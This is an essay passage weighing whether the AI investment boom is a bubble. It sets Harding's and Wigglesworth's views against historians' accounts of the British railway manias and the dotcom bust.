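Wigglesworth's colleague Robin Harding accepts that the AI boom may end in a bust but denies that it is a bubble. In a December 2025 FT column, republished in The Irish Times as *The AI boom is not a bubble*, he defines a bubble as a price above any rational estimate of future returns, which implies mania or euphoria. He sees exuberance in AI but little irrationality, and describes two ways sensible investors can lose money.

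Investors may overestimate a new technology. Nobody knows early on what AI will be able to do or what customers will pay for it, so investors have to guess from very little information. Harding regards guessing too high as an honest mistake about value rather than a bubble. Investors may also be right about the technology but wrong about the companies. In the 1990s they correctly saw that the internet would be enormously valuable, but they bought Yahoo, Lycos and AOL when Google was still a startup working out of a garage.

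Wigglesworth's main argument is that the biggest spenders on AI are defending their existing businesses. AI threatens Alphabet's search business and Meta's social networks, which are among the most valuable near-monopolies in history, so it is worth spending a fortune to defend them even if AI creates little new value. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that holding back was the greater risk.

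Wigglesworth does think irrationality plays a part. He says people must lose their senses to build on this scale, but he offers no proof that investors in AI have done so, and Harding may well be right about the large companies. But much of the disagreement is about terminology, and a lender who is not repaid loses the same amount whether the borrower was deluded or unlucky.

Harding's point about picking the wrong winners also has a limit, because investors can overpay for all the contenders combined. Suppose five start-ups compete for a market that will be worth 100 to a single winner, and each has an equal chance. A price of 20 for each is reasonable. If each trades at 50, every buyer may have a plausible case that their company will win, but together they have paid 250 for something worth 100. The telecoms carriers made a similar mistake when each planned for most of the traffic. Technology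 giants also have good reason to spend to protect their profits, but if they all spend heavily and keep the same customers, they add costs without adding income. Harding has therefore explained how rational companies can earn poor returns on a useful technology, which is close to what Wigglesworth fears.

### Whether the railways justify their manias

The historians Harford consulted object to the idea that manias are a good way to build things. William Quinn, who wrote a history of bubbles with John Turner, said that relying on a bubble left Britain with a badly designed railway network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally. During the railway bubble of the 1830s, the Edinburgh Review complained that two, three or four companies would start rival lines between the same places. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the railway manias, said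 that the 1830s boom eventually rewarded investors who persevered. He called the 1860s boom a disaster for investors and thought it debatable whether society gained more than they lost.

Quinn's comparison with Europe counts against Wigglesworth's remark that "we almost need these". If other countries could plan their railways, Britain did not need a mania to get them. Wigglesworth does not address this. His milder claim that big technological leaps quite often come through manias is easier to defend, because it can be true even if those leaps could have happened another way. Quinn's objection also doesn't cast doubt on the view that a bubble can form around a technology that works, and Britain's railways are a clear example of such a bubble.

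Odlyzko is also unimpressed by the analogy between railways and AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for, but with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality". The Daily Star similarly calls AI more speculative than railways, cars or the internet were during their booms. Wigglesworth grants that the technologies differ, but compares them because of the belief that they will transform the world and the amount of construction involved. He also notes that people once feared passengers would go mad or turn to dust at 30 miles an hour. This only partly answers Odlyzko's objection, because British investors in 1845 could study lines that had been paying dividends for years.

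Odlyzko's doubt about what AI is for has become less convincing. By the end of 2025, Harding could cite serious use in computer programming and more than 800 million weekly users of OpenAI's products. But it is still very hard to forecast what AI companies will earn once competition has pushed down their prices. If Odlyzko were also right about the technology, AI investors would be in greater danger than railway investors were, and the public would gain little from the money they lost.

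Some writers argue that certain bubbles are good. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* discusses a book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who distinguish "inflection" bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past, from more damaging ones, such as the subprime mortgage bubble. Wigglesworth has some sympathy with this view, but he groups bubbles by how much borrowed money is in them, which puts the railways in the same group as American housing.

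VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* similarly argues that bubbles in new technology can bring real benefits when they are funded by selling shares, and that policymakers need not worry much about investors' losses unless AI depends on bank credit or encourages risk-taking elsewhere. Quinn is also reassured by the railway mania of the 1840s, because banks stayed out of it and he thinks the damage was limited. Krugman, however, describes a nasty recession after that mania.

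The cost of the dotcom bubble is hard to add up. The recession that followed was mild, but The Daily Star attributes this to the Federal Reserve cutting short-term interest rates to 1% and to a fiscal stimulus worth 5.5% of GDP. The low rates then helped to fuel the housing boom that ended in the financial crisis of 2008, so anyone who counts the fibre network as a benefit of the bubble also has to decide how much of that crisis to count as a cost.
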